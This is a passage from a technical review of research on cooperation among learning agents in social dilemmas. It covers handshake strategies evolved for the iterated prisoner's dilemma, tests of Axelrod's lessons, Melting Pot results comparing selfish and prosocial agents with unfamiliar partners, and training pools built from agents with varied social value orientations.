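| Always-cooperate | C, C | C, C | D, C | D, C | D, C | 46 | 6 |

When TF1 plays against itself, it loses 2 points to the handshake and none afterward. Tit-for-tat cooperates in round three, which identifies it as a different strategy. It then copies TF1's defection, and neither player cooperates again. The unconditional cooperator fails the same check, and TF1 continues to exploit it.

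The handshake helps TF1 when most players use it. In a group of eleven TF1s and one tit-for-tat player, each TF1 scores 28 points against each of the other ten and 18 against the tit-for-tat player, an average of 27.1 per match. The tit-for-tat player averages 13, so it rarely reproduces. The handshake hurts TF1 when few players use it. A lone TF1 among eleven tit-for-tat players averages 18 points, while they average 28.5.

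The simulations showed the same pattern. In populations of 14, a lone invader took over from TF1 in about 0.3% of cases, averaged over all the opponents. A newcomer with no advantage or disadvantage would take over in 7.1% of cases (1 in 14). Only Collective Strategy, a human-designed strategy that also uses a handshake, resisted invasion better. As an invader, TF1 ranked 46th of 164. The best invader, the 16-state machine that Harper and colleagues had trained to score well in tournaments, took over in 21% of cases. Most good invaders were strategies that don't defect first.

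The signal has to include a defection, since a run of cooperation would look the same as the opening of any friendly strategy. It is also better not to defect in round one, because some opponents punish that especially hard. No one programmed these considerations in, but within 50 generations selection produced more than one handshake that satisfies them. TF2's handshake is a single cooperation followed by two defections, which already differs from TF1's in round two, so the two agents don't recognize each other. They fail to cooperate with each other even though they came out of nearly the same training and cooperate almost perfectly with their own copies. Self-play scores would not reveal this. People have also used handshakes deliberately. Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, mention a 2004 contest in which one team's 60 entries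 recognized one another.

TF3 has no handshake and cooperates with any partner that also cooperates. It evolved in a population of 8, with 1% noise and only 8 internal states, so it isn't clear which difference explains the lack of a handshake. Noise is a plausible reason because a three-round handshake depends on six moves. At 5% noise, all six come out as intended only 74% of the time, so about a quarter of meetings between relatives would go wrong. Knight and colleagues expect noise to make handshakes brittle, although they cite earlier work on a design that tolerates errors.

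### What selection rewards

Knight and colleagues attribute the handshakes to the training objective. Some simpler strategies that they trained with different objectives support this explanation. These strategies look only at the previous round, and the table gives their probabilities of cooperating.

| Training objective | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After only it defected | After both defected |
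|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 1 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Taking over a population (typical result) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own payoff minus the partner's | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule trained on its own payoff sometimes forgives, while the typical rule trained to take over is Grudger, which never forgives. The rule trained to outscore its partner breaks off mutual cooperation about once in 18 rounds and then defects for good, so it would soon exploit an unconditional cooperator. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* (2025) combines two of these objectives, rewarding learning agents both for their own payoff and for their advantage over classic opponents. This training produced a reciprocating strategy with two rounds of memory, so rewarding agents partly for beating their partners need not destroy cooperation.

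### How the advice changes with the field

Axelrod drew four lessons from his tournaments: don't envy the partner's payoff, don't defect first, reciprocate both cooperation and defection, and don't be too clever. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) tested these lessons in about 45,600 tournaments, each with between 3 and 195 strategies drawn at random from the library. Some tournaments added noise, some ended each match at random, and some did both. For these variants, the main analysis includes only tournaments with noise levels and ending probabilities of at most 10%.

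In the table, a positive correlation means that strategies which cooperated more tended to finish higher.

| Tournament | Best typical finish | Correlation of cooperation with success |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed length, no noise | Trained hidden Markov model | 0.32 |
| Noise | DBS | −0.30 |
| Random ending | Trained 16-state machine | 0.06 |
| Noise and random ending | Raider, an evolved state machine | −0.60 |

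Two of Axelrod's lessons hold with conditions. Not defecting first helps when there is no noise or when matches are long. Reciprocity still helps, but Glynatsi and colleagues recommend quicker retaliation in short matches and more generosity under noise. Their regressions give limited support for generosity, though, because cooperating after a partner's betrayal was associated with a lower rank in every type of tournament, and noise only weakened the association. Their results reverse the other two lessons, since complex strategies did well and so did slightly envious ones that exploited some opponents.

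Their fifth property, adapting to the population, is new. Winners typically cooperated about as often as the average entrant. That is hard to follow as advice because a player doesn't know the average in advance. A reciprocator ends up near the average by answering in kind, which may help explain why tit-for-tat did so well in Axelrod's field. Glynatsi and Knight report that in the random fields of the same data set, tit-for-tat typically finished about a third of the way down when there was no noise and the length was fixed. Knight, Campbell and colleagues found it hard to dislodge from first place as long as Axelrod's original entries made up most of the field. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reanalyzed data from the first tournament and concluded that its success also depends on the tournament's design, the criterion of success and the payoffs.

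The advice can fail completely when matches are short. When Glynatsi and Knight included every ending probability from 0 to 1, constant defection had the second-best typical finish. Defection did well because, in the earlier calculation for tit-for-tat, mutual cooperation is stable only if another round follows with probability of at least 2/3, and about two thirds of these randomly drawn tournaments fell below that. When they kept only the tournaments with an ending probability below 10%, defectors no longer dominated the top places.

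The 16-state machine trained with noise came second or fourth in each of the four tournament types in the table, a better record across conditions than any specialist had. But every tournament drew a new sample of opponents from the same library, and the machine had trained against much of that library. The samples changed how common each kind of opponent was, but hardly tested the machine against kinds it had not trained against.

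## Melting Pot: selfish and prosocial agents meet strangers

Harper and colleagues tested their evolved strategies mostly against opponents from training. Melting Pot, a benchmark from DeepMind, keeps its test partners out of training. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, with 21 small video games for 2 to 16 players and about 85 test situations. They used it to compare selfish agents, trained on their own reward, with prosocial agents, trained on their group's reward. Prosocial training is an obvious remedy to try when selfish learners end up defecting.

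### Substrates, backgrounds and scenarios

A substrate is the physical part of a game: the map, the objects and the rules. A scenario is a substrate plus a background population of unfamiliar players. Researchers may train their agents in the substrate by any method and for any length of time, but never with the background population. The agents stop learning during the test, although an agent with memory can still respond to what it sees within an episode.

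The main score is the average expected return of the focal players, which are the agents under test. The background players' rewards don't count toward it.

Leibo and colleagues explain the test modes using the example of a self-driving car maker that cannot know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority. In visitor mode, background players outnumber focal players, so the agents have to fit in with strangers. In resident mode, the focal players are the majority and a few strangers join them. Some scenarios split the players evenly. A resident score depends largely on how the focal agents treat one another, so a visitor score is a better measure of how they deal with strangers.

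In universalization mode, copies of a single trained agent fill every player slot, so there are no strangers. This tests what would happen if everyone behaved as that agent does. A group in which one agent does the unpleasant work and the others benefit can score well in training, but it will do badly in this mode.

Returns differ greatly between games, so Leibo and colleagues rescale them in each scenario from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best. The worst is usually an agent that moves at random, and the best is usually an "exploiter", which trains directly in the test scenario on its own reward for up to a billion steps. The exploiter approximates the best that a selfish learner can do with those co-players, though it doesn't necessarily exploit them. Its score is a poor upper limit when doing well requires several focal players to cooperate.

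### How the strangers were made

Leibo and colleagues also trained the background players, which they call bots, with reinforcement learning. Each game records events such as eating an apple or hitting another player with a beam, and a designer can reward a bot for chosen events. A bot rewarded for collecting "cooperate" items becomes a nearly unconditional cooperator.

For more complicated behavior, the designers trained one network to pursue several goals on command and wrote a short script to switch between them. In the game Clean Up, this produced a bot that cleans a river only while others are cleaning it. In another game, pairs of players must share a room of apples and guard its two entrances. Learning agents rarely manage this, so the designers penalized bots for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. The resulting bots guard one entrance and harvest only their own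 half, which makes them good partners even though they haven't learned anything general about trust.

Before using a bot, the designers watched it play 10 to 30 episodes with other bots and rejected it if it didn't behave as intended. Even so, a learned "cooperator" is less exact than a scripted one.

### Training without engineered variety

The experiment used three learning algorithms. A3C is a well-established general method, V-MPO is a newer one that had done very well on single-agent tasks, and OPRE was designed for games with several agents. For a game with N players, N agents learned together for a billion steps each, with each agent taking one place in every episode.

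These agents trained only with the other members of their own group, which included no scripted partners, saved checkpoints or agents with different motives. The experiment therefore tests learning together, without the deliberately varied pool of partners used in fictitious co-play. Each algorithm had only one training run per game, so a difference between two individual scores could be luck. Patterns that hold for all three algorithms deserve more confidence.

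Each algorithm had a selfish and a prosocial version. In the prosocial version, the players shared their rewards during training, so each agent learned to maximize the group's average reward. This made training a common-payoff game, but the test score still counted only the focal agents' own rewards.

### Good at home, poor abroad

Several of the games put a familiar payoff matrix inside a small world. Players walk around collecting items that stand for the available choices, then fire a beam at another player to start an interaction. The items determine how strongly each player is committed to a choice. The prisoner's dilemma version uses Axelrod's payoffs, except that a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5. A player carrying three cooperate items and one defect item counts as cooperating with probability 3/4. Against a full cooperator it earns 3.25, and its partner earns 2.25. The player with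 the lower reward, or the player that was hit if they tie, then leaves the game for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps.

In the stag hunt, a player who hunts stag gets 4 if the partner does the same and 0 otherwise, while a player who hunts hare always gets 2. In Bach or Stravinsky, two players get a reward only if they choose the same composer, and the choice of composer determines which of them gets 3 and which gets 2. The table shows average focal returns for the two algorithms that Leibo and colleagues single out.

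| Co-players | Selfish A3C | Prosocial A3C | Selfish OPRE | Prosocial OPRE | Exploiter | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt: own training group | 29.8 | 26.0 | 29.5 | 41.6 | – | 1.2 |
| Stag hunt: seven stag hunters | 34.2 | 20.9 | 34.1 | 16.4 | 65.9 | 2.7 |
| Stag hunt: seven hare hunters | 28.6 | 6.6 | 26.4 | 2.4 | 54.4 | 1.3 |
| Bach or Stravinsky: own training group | 10.8 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 10.6 | – | 0.4 |
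| Bach or Stravinsky: players who always pick Bach | 8.3 | 1.9 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 14.9 | 0.1 |

The prosocial agents did about as well as the selfish ones when playing with their own groups, and prosocial OPRE did clearly better in the stag hunt. But the prosocial agents did much worse than the selfish ones with strangers, in some cases scoring nearly as low as random play. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The prosocial agents had learned only cooperative strategies in self-play, so defectors could exploit them in the test.

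That explanation at least partly fits the test with hare hunters. An agent that keeps hunting stag among them earns nothing. But a hare hunter gets 2 whatever its partner does, so it gains from its partner's mistake only because the loser has to leave the game for a while. The explanation doesn't fit the other two tests, where the partners were stag hunters, who cooperate, and Bach players, who stick to one choice. The prosocial agents earned roughly 40% to 80% less than the selfish ones there too.

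A lack of practice with unfamiliar conventions could explain some of this, as it does in Overcooked. The shared reward could also contribute. In training, a prosocial agent loses nothing when another player collects a reward in its place or when it is the one that has to leave after a tie, but among strangers both reduce its score. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

### Defectors, cooperators and weak retaliation

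Exploitation is much clearer in the prisoner's dilemma. The next table gives the range of scores across the three algorithms in an eight-player game.

| Co-players | Selfish agents | Prosocial agents | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own training group | 7.1–7.3 | 18.6–22.8 | – |
| Six focal agents with two defectors | 7.0–7.4 | 6.2–6.6 | 7.8 |
| Six focal agents with two cooperators | 10.7–10.8 | 11.9–13.8 | 11.5 |
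| One focal agent with seven cooperators | 21.3–30.9 | 5.5–6.0 | 55.7 |
| One focal agent with seven bots that retaliate after two defections | 33.3–52.3 | 7.5–10.1 | 60.8 |
| One focal agent with seven bots that retaliate after one defection | 24.1–32.9 | 7.9–9.1 | 36.8 |

Prosocial training nearly tripled the group's return. When defectors replaced two of the eight players, the prosocial agents' return fell by about two thirds, while the selfish agents' return barely changed. This left the prosocial agents about 1 point below the selfish ones.

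The selfish agents' high scores in the visitor scenarios are less admirable. Among unconditional cooperators, they earned around four or five times as much as the prosocial agents, probably by defecting. Leibo and colleagues say that a rational visitor should exploit these bots. The benchmark's main score therefore counts successful exploitation as good generalization, whereas the cooperator test in the first section was meant to expose it.

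More surprisingly, selfish agents also did well among bots that retaliate. Leibo and colleagues expected the best strategy to be cooperating until near the end of the episode. But the selfish A3C agent, whose low self-play score suggests that it had learned to defect, scored within 15% of the exploiter both when the bots tolerated no defections and when they tolerated one. It scored 32.9 points in the first case and 52.3 in the second. Defecting once against each of seven full cooperators would score 28 points, and defecting twice would score 56. This rough count suggests that the agent gained its points by exploiting the bots before they retaliated. Retaliation then had little time to hurt it, because an episode has only about four rounds in which everyone returns to the game. A winner also keeps its items and can go straight on to the next victim.

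Meeting defectors in training might have taught the prosocial agents to protect themselves in the stag hunt. A stag hunter and a hare hunter earn 2 between them, while two hare hunters earn 4, so even an agent trained on the total reward should switch to hare when its partner won't hunt stag. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, a cooperator and a defector earn 4 between them, while two defectors earn only 2. As long as the total includes the defector's reward and retaliation won't change the defector's behavior, cooperating still maximizes the prosocial agent's training reward, so more varied partners wouldn't teach it to protect itself.

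### Where selfish agents earn nothing

In Clean Up, seven players earn 1 point for each apple they eat. Apples grow only if the nearby river stays fairly clean, and cleaning it means leaving the orchard while others eat. The table again gives ranges across the three algorithms.

| Co-players | Selfish agents | Prosocial agents | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own training group | 0.0 | 36.9–188.6 | – |
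| Four focal agents with three who never clean | 0.0 | 3.5–28.4 | 0.0 |
| Six focal agents with one bot that cleans if another player does | 35.7–76.8 | 124.9–250.5 | 160.3 |
| Three focal agents with four who mostly clean | 91.5–330.6 | 290.7–380.3 | 722.6 |
| Copies of a single trained agent | 0.0–0.9 | 13.5–20.9 | – |

Only the prosocial agents learned to do clearly better than random play. Each selfish agent did better in the short run by leaving the river to others, and in the end nobody had any apples. The exploiters were also selfish, so they scored zero when placed with three free riders. In this scenario, the prosocial agents scored higher than the exploiters, whose score was supposed to be the upper limit.

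Free riders still hurt the prosocial agents badly. Prosocial V-MPO had the best score in training, 188.6, but scored only 28.4 when three players never cleaned. Its score dropped to 13.5 when all seven players were copies of one agent, which suggests that its training group had relied on a fixed division of labor between cleaners and eaters. Selfish agents can do better than prosocial ones when strangers do the cleaning. Alongside the four altruistic bots, selfish OPRE scored 330.6 and prosocial OPRE 290.7, though the prosocial agents scored higher with the other two algorithms.

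In Commons Harvest: Open, restraint helped prosocial agents when they met a few overharvesters but hurt them when they met many. The game's 16 players pick apples that grow back much as they do in HarvestPatch. In training, selfish groups earned about 16 points per player, less than the 30 earned by random agents, which pick too clumsily to destroy the orchard. Prosocial groups earned 51 to 66. When two greedy bots joined fourteen focal agents, the prosocial agents earned 16 to 25 and the selfish ones 16. When six bots joined ten focal agents, the prosocial agents fell to between 5.5 and 13.4, while the selfish agents stayed at about 16.

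Across the whole benchmark, the selfish versions scored higher on average, and exploitation is only one reason. Sharing a reward among many players also makes it hard for an agent to learn which of its own actions helped, and it lets an agent collect its share while others do the work. In the cooperative game Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles, the prosocial OPRE agents had already failed in training, before they met any strangers, earning 5.1 compared with 237.9 for selfish OPRE.

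### What the background players received

Since the main score leaves out the background players, Leibo and colleagues propose two secondary measures. One is the background players' average return. The other is how equal their returns are, calculated as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, with negative returns counted as zero, so it equals 1 when they all earn the same. The researchers suggest that a drop in either measure could be a sign of side effects on people if the agents were deployed.

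On average, background players earned more with prosocial agents than with selfish ones, although the selfish agents had higher focal returns. The exceptions were Chemistry and Collaborative Cooking, a game modeled on Overcooked, where the prosocial agents had not learned to play properly and made poor partners. In Chicken, prosocial agents greatly raised the background players' average return but made individual returns slightly less equal. Leibo and colleagues think this was because only some of the bots found a prosocial agent to cooperate with or exploit.

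These comparisons leave out zero-sum games and resident scenarios, so they cover the strangers whom a selfish visitor might exploit, but not the two defectors in the prisoner's dilemma or the three free riders in Clean Up. A higher background return could also come from either a fair partner or a victim, since both leave the stranger better off, so it helps to read it together with the focal return. In Chicken, a selfish A3C agent visiting seven peaceful bots earned 70.2, and a prosocial one earned 26.4.

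### A different result in Melting Pot 2.0

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios and ran each training three times. Prosocial agents again did worse overall, and again only they clearly beat random play in Clean Up. But this time they also did best in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and two versions of Commons Harvest.

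Changes to the rules may explain part of the reversal. After an interaction, both players now leave the game for the same amount of time and lose their items, so a defector can no longer remove one cooperator and move straight to the next. The new two-player games usually have more than 50 interactions per episode, which gives players time to retaliate. They also end at random after step 1,000, so no one can safely defect in a known last round. But the learning algorithms also changed, and the results don't show how much each change contributed.

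The test partners matter too. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, there are ten scenarios:

| Partner | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Cooperates | 1 |
| Defects | 1 |
| Either cooperates or defects throughout | 1 |
| Cooperates until its partner has defected once, or twice | 2 |
| Plays tit-for-tat, with or without occasional extra defections | 2 |
| Cooperates for a while, then defects | 1 |
| Defects until punished, then plays tit-for-tat, with or without occasional extra defections | 2 |

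Six of the ten partners can sustain cooperation with an agent that responds to them properly, and an average over this set will favor cooperative agents more than an average over mostly unconditional partners would. The last two partners are especially useful because they separate conditional cooperation from unconditional cooperation and constant defection. With the Axelrod payoffs used here, an unconditional cooperator gets 0 per interaction with either of these partners. A constant defector gets about 1, since the partner's tit-for-tat only copies its defections. An agent that punishes the partner and then returns to cooperation can get close to 3.

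Agapiou and colleagues also warn that the rescaled scores can mislead. In Coins, the game Lerer and Peysakhovich used, random agents lost so many points that every trained agent looked good by comparison, although none had learned to cooperate. In one Collaborative Cooking scenario, random agents beat all the trained ones because they kept out of the way of competent bots. The ranking of the algorithms also seems to depend on implementation details. Between the two studies, a revised A3C moved from last place to first, probably because of an added component that keeps very large and very small rewards on a common scale.

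Neither study trained its tested agents with deliberately varied partners. Later work did, including studies of partners with different social preferences and entries to a 2023 Melting Pot contest. In *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) train a single agent with a stored pool of teammates and opponents. The agent searches records of their earlier behavior for useful examples, and a second network uses these to adjust the agent's policy to the players it currently faces. They report that the method outperforms established baselines with unfamiliar teammates and opponents on Melting Pot and two other benchmarks. The design keeps separate memories for teammates and opponents, but the two are hard to distinguish in a prisoner's dilemma, where the same player can switch roles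 from one round to the next. A higher return in that game could also come from recognizing either whom to trust or whom to exploit.

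## Best responses to partners with varied social preferences

Giving each training partner a different attitude to other players' rewards can make the partners more varied than those in the Melting Pot studies. In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues built a pool of such partners, trained a selfish agent to do as well as possible with them, and tested that agent with unfamiliar partners from Melting Pot.

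The attitude they varied, social value orientation (SVO), comes from social psychology. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011) describe it in *Measuring Social Value Orientation* as how much concern people have for others. In their test, the *SVO Slider*, people say how they would divide resources between themselves and someone else. The answers distinguish altruistic, prosocial, individualistic and competitive people.

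### An angle between selfishness and altruism

For a learning agent, a single angle θ can stand for its orientation. Madhushani and colleagues replaced each partner's reward during training with an effective reward:

r̂ = r cos θ + r̄ sin θ

Here r is the agent's own reward and r̄ is the mean reward of the other players, which in a two-player game is the partner's reward. The formula comes from *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022), a study in which people played Coins with trained agents.

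At 0° the agent learns only from its own reward, and at 90° only from other players' rewards. At 45° the two count equally, so in a two-player game the agent learns to maximize their total reward, as Melting Pot's prosocial agents did. At negative angles, the agent gains when others lose. For the two-player games, Madhushani and colleagues chose −15° (mildly competitive), 0° (selfish), and 60° and 75° (both prosocial, weighting the partner's reward more than the agent's own).

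In an earlier study, *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) used each agent's angle θ as a target. They expressed the actual division of rewards as the angle whose tangent is r̄/r, and subtracted a penalty that grew with the gap between that angle and θ. An agent with a 45° target therefore receives no penalty when rewards are equal, however small they are. They trained populations of 30 agents, five playing at a time, in HarvestPatch and in Cleanup, the river-cleaning game. Populations with mixed angles had a higher median return than populations with one shared angle, at 27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup.

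In Cleanup, mixed populations with an average angle of 45° or less earned almost nothing as a group, while those averaging 75° earned more than any others. Variety alone therefore did not ensure a high group reward. McKee and colleagues describe the policies from mixed populations as more general, but they scored the agents within their own training populations, so the results don't show how the agents would behave with unfamiliar partners.

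### How the angle changes each game

The cosine formula has quite different effects in the three two-player games. Melting Pot 2.0 uses the Axelrod payoffs for its prisoner's dilemma. Its stag hunt keeps the earlier payoffs, so a player gets 4 for hunting stag together, 0 for hunting it alone and 2 for hunting hare. In its version of Chicken, a player gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 for cooperating alone, 5 for defecting alone and 0 if both defect.

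In the prisoner's dilemma, a bot with an angle of 60° gets more effective reward from cooperating than from defecting, whatever its partner does. If the partner defects, cooperating gives the bot 0 and the partner 5, for an effective reward of about 4.3, while defecting gives an effective reward of about 1.4. If the partner cooperates, the bot's effective reward is 4.1 for cooperating and 2.5 for defecting.

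The next table extends this calculation to all four angles. It shows when cooperating gives the higher effective reward in a single interaction, depending on how likely the partner is to cooperate.

| Angle | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15° | Never | Partner cooperates more than 68% of the time | Partner cooperates less than 23% of the time |
| 0° | Never | More than 50% | Less than 50% |
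| 60° | Always | More than 18% | Less than 98% |
| 75° | Always | More than 11% | Always |

In the stag hunt, a prosocial bot has reason to hunt stag even with an unreliable partner, but at every angle it still does better by hunting hare if its partner is certain to hunt hare. In the prisoner's dilemma, the bots' incentives don't depend on what the partner does, and no other angle would have rewarded a bot for matching its partner. Defection is always better below about 14°, and cooperation is always better above about 34°. In between, the game becomes Chicken, where the best reply is the opposite of the partner's choice. Repeated play could still lead a bot to reciprocate, but the angle itself gives it no incentive to do so.

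Madhushani and colleagues trained one bot per angle in each game, for a billion frames. Each bot played with a copy of itself in half the episodes and with a different bot in the other half. For comparison, they trained four selfish bots in the same way, and they repeated everything with three random seeds.

Variety among the bots was measured by counting the cooperate and defect items each bot was carrying when it interacted, averaged over 500 interactions. The four selfish bots carried similar mixtures, while the SVO bots differed clearly from one another, with those at higher angles behaving more cooperatively.

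### Training on the bots and testing on ten others

They then froze the bots and trained a new agent, the best-response agent, with them for another billion frames, using only the agent's own reward. A second version trained with the ordinary selfish bots. Two more used fictitious co-play, the Overcooked method, which added early and middle checkpoints of the bots to the pool.

The test used Melting Pot's ten scenarios for each two-player game. The partners follow the same ten rules in every game, but the best reply to them varies. The table draws on Agapiou and colleagues' guidance for each scenario and assumes that the agent already knows its partner's rule.

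| Partner | Stag hunt | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either cooperates or defects throughout | Do the same | Do the opposite | Defect |
| Cooperates | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| Defects | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| Cooperates until the agent has defected once | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Cooperates until the agent has defected twice | Cooperate | Defect once, then cooperate | Defect once, then cooperate |
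| Plays tit-for-tat, with or without extra defections (2 scenarios) | Cooperate | Alternate | Cooperate |
| Cooperates three times, then defects | Cooperate, then defect | Defect, then cooperate | Defect |
| Defects until punished, then plays tit-for-tat, with or without extra defections (2 scenarios) | Punish, then cooperate | Punish, then alternate | Punish, then cooperate |

In Chicken, the best response to a tit-for-tat partner is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, because the agent then gets 5 and 2 in turn, an average of 3.5, while steady cooperation gives it 3.

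The prisoner's dilemma is harder than the table suggests because the agent has to work out its partner's rule as it plays. Until the agent defects, a partner that tolerates one defection looks exactly like one that tolerates none. Agapiou and colleagues therefore recommend simply cooperating with both, because testing the stricter partner ruins the rest of the episode.

### Matching, opposing and always defecting

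Madhushani and colleagues plotted each best-response agent's cooperation rate against that of its test partner. They counted an agent as cooperating if it carried more cooperate items than defect items.

In the stag hunt, the agent trained with SVO bots tended to cooperate with cooperators and defect with defectors, although it occasionally cooperated with a constant defector. The agent trained with selfish bots had met only partners that hunted hare, and it always hunted hare.

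In Chicken, the agent trained with SVO bots tended to do the opposite of its partner, giving way to defectors and defecting against cooperators. The agent trained with selfish bots also mixed cooperation and defection, but without regard to its partner. The first agent's policy is conditional, but it isn't conditional cooperation, because it exploits partners who cooperate.

In the prisoner's dilemma, every best-response agent defected against every partner, whichever bots it had trained with.

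The scores below are averages over each game's scenarios, on Melting Pot's scale from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best. Random agents scored 0 throughout.

| Game | Best response to SVO bots | Fictitious co-play, SVO bots | Best response to selfish bots | Fictitious co-play, selfish bots | Selfish bots themselves | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.876 | 0.830 | 0.856 | 0.847 | 0.850 | 0.988 |
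| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.668 | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0.958 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.738 | 0.702 | 0.777 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 1.000 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.764 | 0.612 | 0.846 | 0.660 | 0.900 |

Madhushani and colleagues conclude that varied preferences improve performance with strangers in some situations. The table supports this only for the stag hunt, where the best response to SVO bots beat the ordinary selfish bots by 0.026. It did worse than the selfish bots in the other three games. With three training runs and no error ranges in the table, even the stag hunt result could be partly luck.

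In the stag hunt, the agent's occasional cooperation with defectors lowered its score, because under their payoff matrix hunting stag alone earns 0 and hunting hare earns 2. They also mistakenly argue that this cooperation made no difference to the agent's score because both choices earn the same against a defector. The agent still came first among the trained agents.

The results in Chicken fit less well with the idea that conditional behavior helps agents do well with strangers. The agent trained with SVO bots adapted to its partner but scored lower than the agent that didn't adapt. Madhushani and colleagues attribute this to the choice of test partners, most of which defect or tend to defect. All the trained agents cooperated about equally often with constant defectors, but the agents trained on selfish bots cooperated more and scored higher with partners that cooperated around 40% of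 the time.

Reciprocators may have added to the problem. An agent that plays the opposite of its partner's last move falls into a four-round cycle with tit-for-tat, earning 5, 0, 2 and 3. It averages 2.5 per round, less than the 3 it could get by always cooperating. The learned policy may be subtler, but it did not train with reciprocators.

Externality Mushrooms is a five-player game with incentives like those of Chicken. Some kinds of mushroom reward only the eater, and others reward only the other players. The game's pool included a fifth SVO bot, at 90°. Fictitious co-play did best here, probably because its partners varied in skill. It did better with selfish bots (0.846) than with SVO bots (0.764).

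Madhushani and colleagues could not explain one result, the scores in the prisoner's dilemma, which they call surprising and leave to future work. They expected similar scores because every best-response agent defected against everyone. But training with selfish bots gave 0.777 and training with SVO bots gave 0.738, and the gap between the two fictitious co-play agents was wider.

The measure of cooperation may miss differences between agents, because it counts an agent with two defect items and one cooperate item as a defector, just like an agent with five and one. Against a fully committed defector, the first mixture earns 2/3 of a point per interaction and the second earns 5/6. Agents also differ in how quickly they collect items and start the next interaction, which affects their total for the episode. An agent trained mostly among defectors might have become more efficient at playing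 against them, though nobody has tested this.

### Why a varied pool had a single best response

A selfish agent benefits from telling its partners apart only if different partners call for different replies. In the stag hunt and Chicken they do, even when every partner is unconditional, meaning that its behavior doesn't depend on what the agent does. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best reply to every unconditional partner. If the partner cooperates with probability q, defecting earns the agent 5q + (1 − q) per round and cooperating earns it 3q. Defecting is better by 1 + q, which is positive for every q.

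The SVO bots in this game had learned either to cooperate or to defect, regardless of what their partners did. Constant defection was therefore the best response to every bot, even though the bots cooperated at different rates. Item counts showed that the bots were diverse, but not whether a bot's behavior depended on its partner's actions. Only that kind of variety could have made cooperation worthwhile for a selfish agent. The agent trained with these bots later defected against all six kinds of test partner, although each would have kept cooperating if the agent had cooperated.

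### Adding reciprocators to the pool

To calculate the effect of reciprocators, suppose a share p of the pool plays tit-for-tat and the rest is split equally between constant cooperators and constant defectors. Each match lasts ten rounds, with the Axelrod payoffs and no special defection in the last round.

Another strategy, besides always-defect and tit-for-tat, is a prober that defects in round one. If its partner also defected in that round, when it had nothing to retaliate for, the prober keeps defecting. Otherwise it cooperates in round two. If the partner retaliates in that round, the prober cooperates from then on, and if not, it defects for the rest of the match. This makes it slightly smarter than the prober in the first section, which wasted two rounds cooperating with a constant defector.

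| Agent | With constant cooperator | With constant defector | With tit-for-tat | Average over the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 50 | 10 | 14 | 30 − 16p |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 30 | 19.5 + 10.5p |
| Prober | 48 | 10 | 29 | 29 |

With no reciprocators, always-defect is the best strategy, as in the experiment. The prober overtakes it once the share of tit-for-tat players, p, exceeds 1/16, so discriminating between partners is worthwhile even when few of them reciprocate. Tit-for-tat overtakes always-defect when p reaches about 0.40, but it doesn't overtake the prober until p reaches about 0.90.

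Over most of the range, then, the pool rewards an agent for cooperating with partners who can retaliate and exploiting those who can't. The agent would pass the reciprocator test and the defector test, but it would leave an unconditional cooperator with 3 points, compared with 30 from mutual cooperation. Adding some reciprocators to a varied pool would probably stop the collapse into constant defection, but it would not necessarily produce an agent that treats strangers who trust it well.

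The thresholds depend on the number of probes and the length of the match. A prober that defects in both of the first two rounds averages 30 − 3p, which beats always-defect for any p above zero and beats the single-probe version when p is below 1/3. Longer matches favor probing even more, because the probe loses 1 point against tit-for-tat at any match length, while the gain from exploiting a cooperator grows with each round. In a match of T rounds, the single-probe agent outscores tit-for-tat when p is below (2T − 1)/(2T + 1), or 0.98 for 50 rounds.

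The kind of retaliation matters more than any of this. If Grudgers, who never forgive a defection, replace the tit-for-tat players, the prober gets only 12 from them, because it cooperates in rounds two and three before going back to defecting. Its average falls to 29 − 17p, which is below always-defect at every p. Always-defect is then the better choice up to about p = 0.40, and tit-for-tat is better above that. The risk of permanent retaliation thus favors tit-for-tat at a far lower share of reciprocators than before. This risk may also have restrained the evolved strategies of Harper and colleagues.

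### Preferences that agents have to guess

Varied social preferences can also produce reciprocity, as Baker (2020) found in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*. His method draws new weights each episode for how much the players share one another's rewards, and each agent sees only a noisy version of those weights, with its own level of noise. An agent that can't be sure whether its partner is a friend has to judge by the partner's behavior, and once agents respond to behavior, their partners benefit from cooperating with them. The SVO bots, by contrast, each had one fixed angle and no reason to watch their partners. Baker then tested his agents in the original repeated prisoner's dilemma, with purely selfish rewards and no noise. They cooperated with copies of themselves and defected more against a constant defector than against a constant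 cooperator. Agents trained on selfish rewards alone ended up always defecting.

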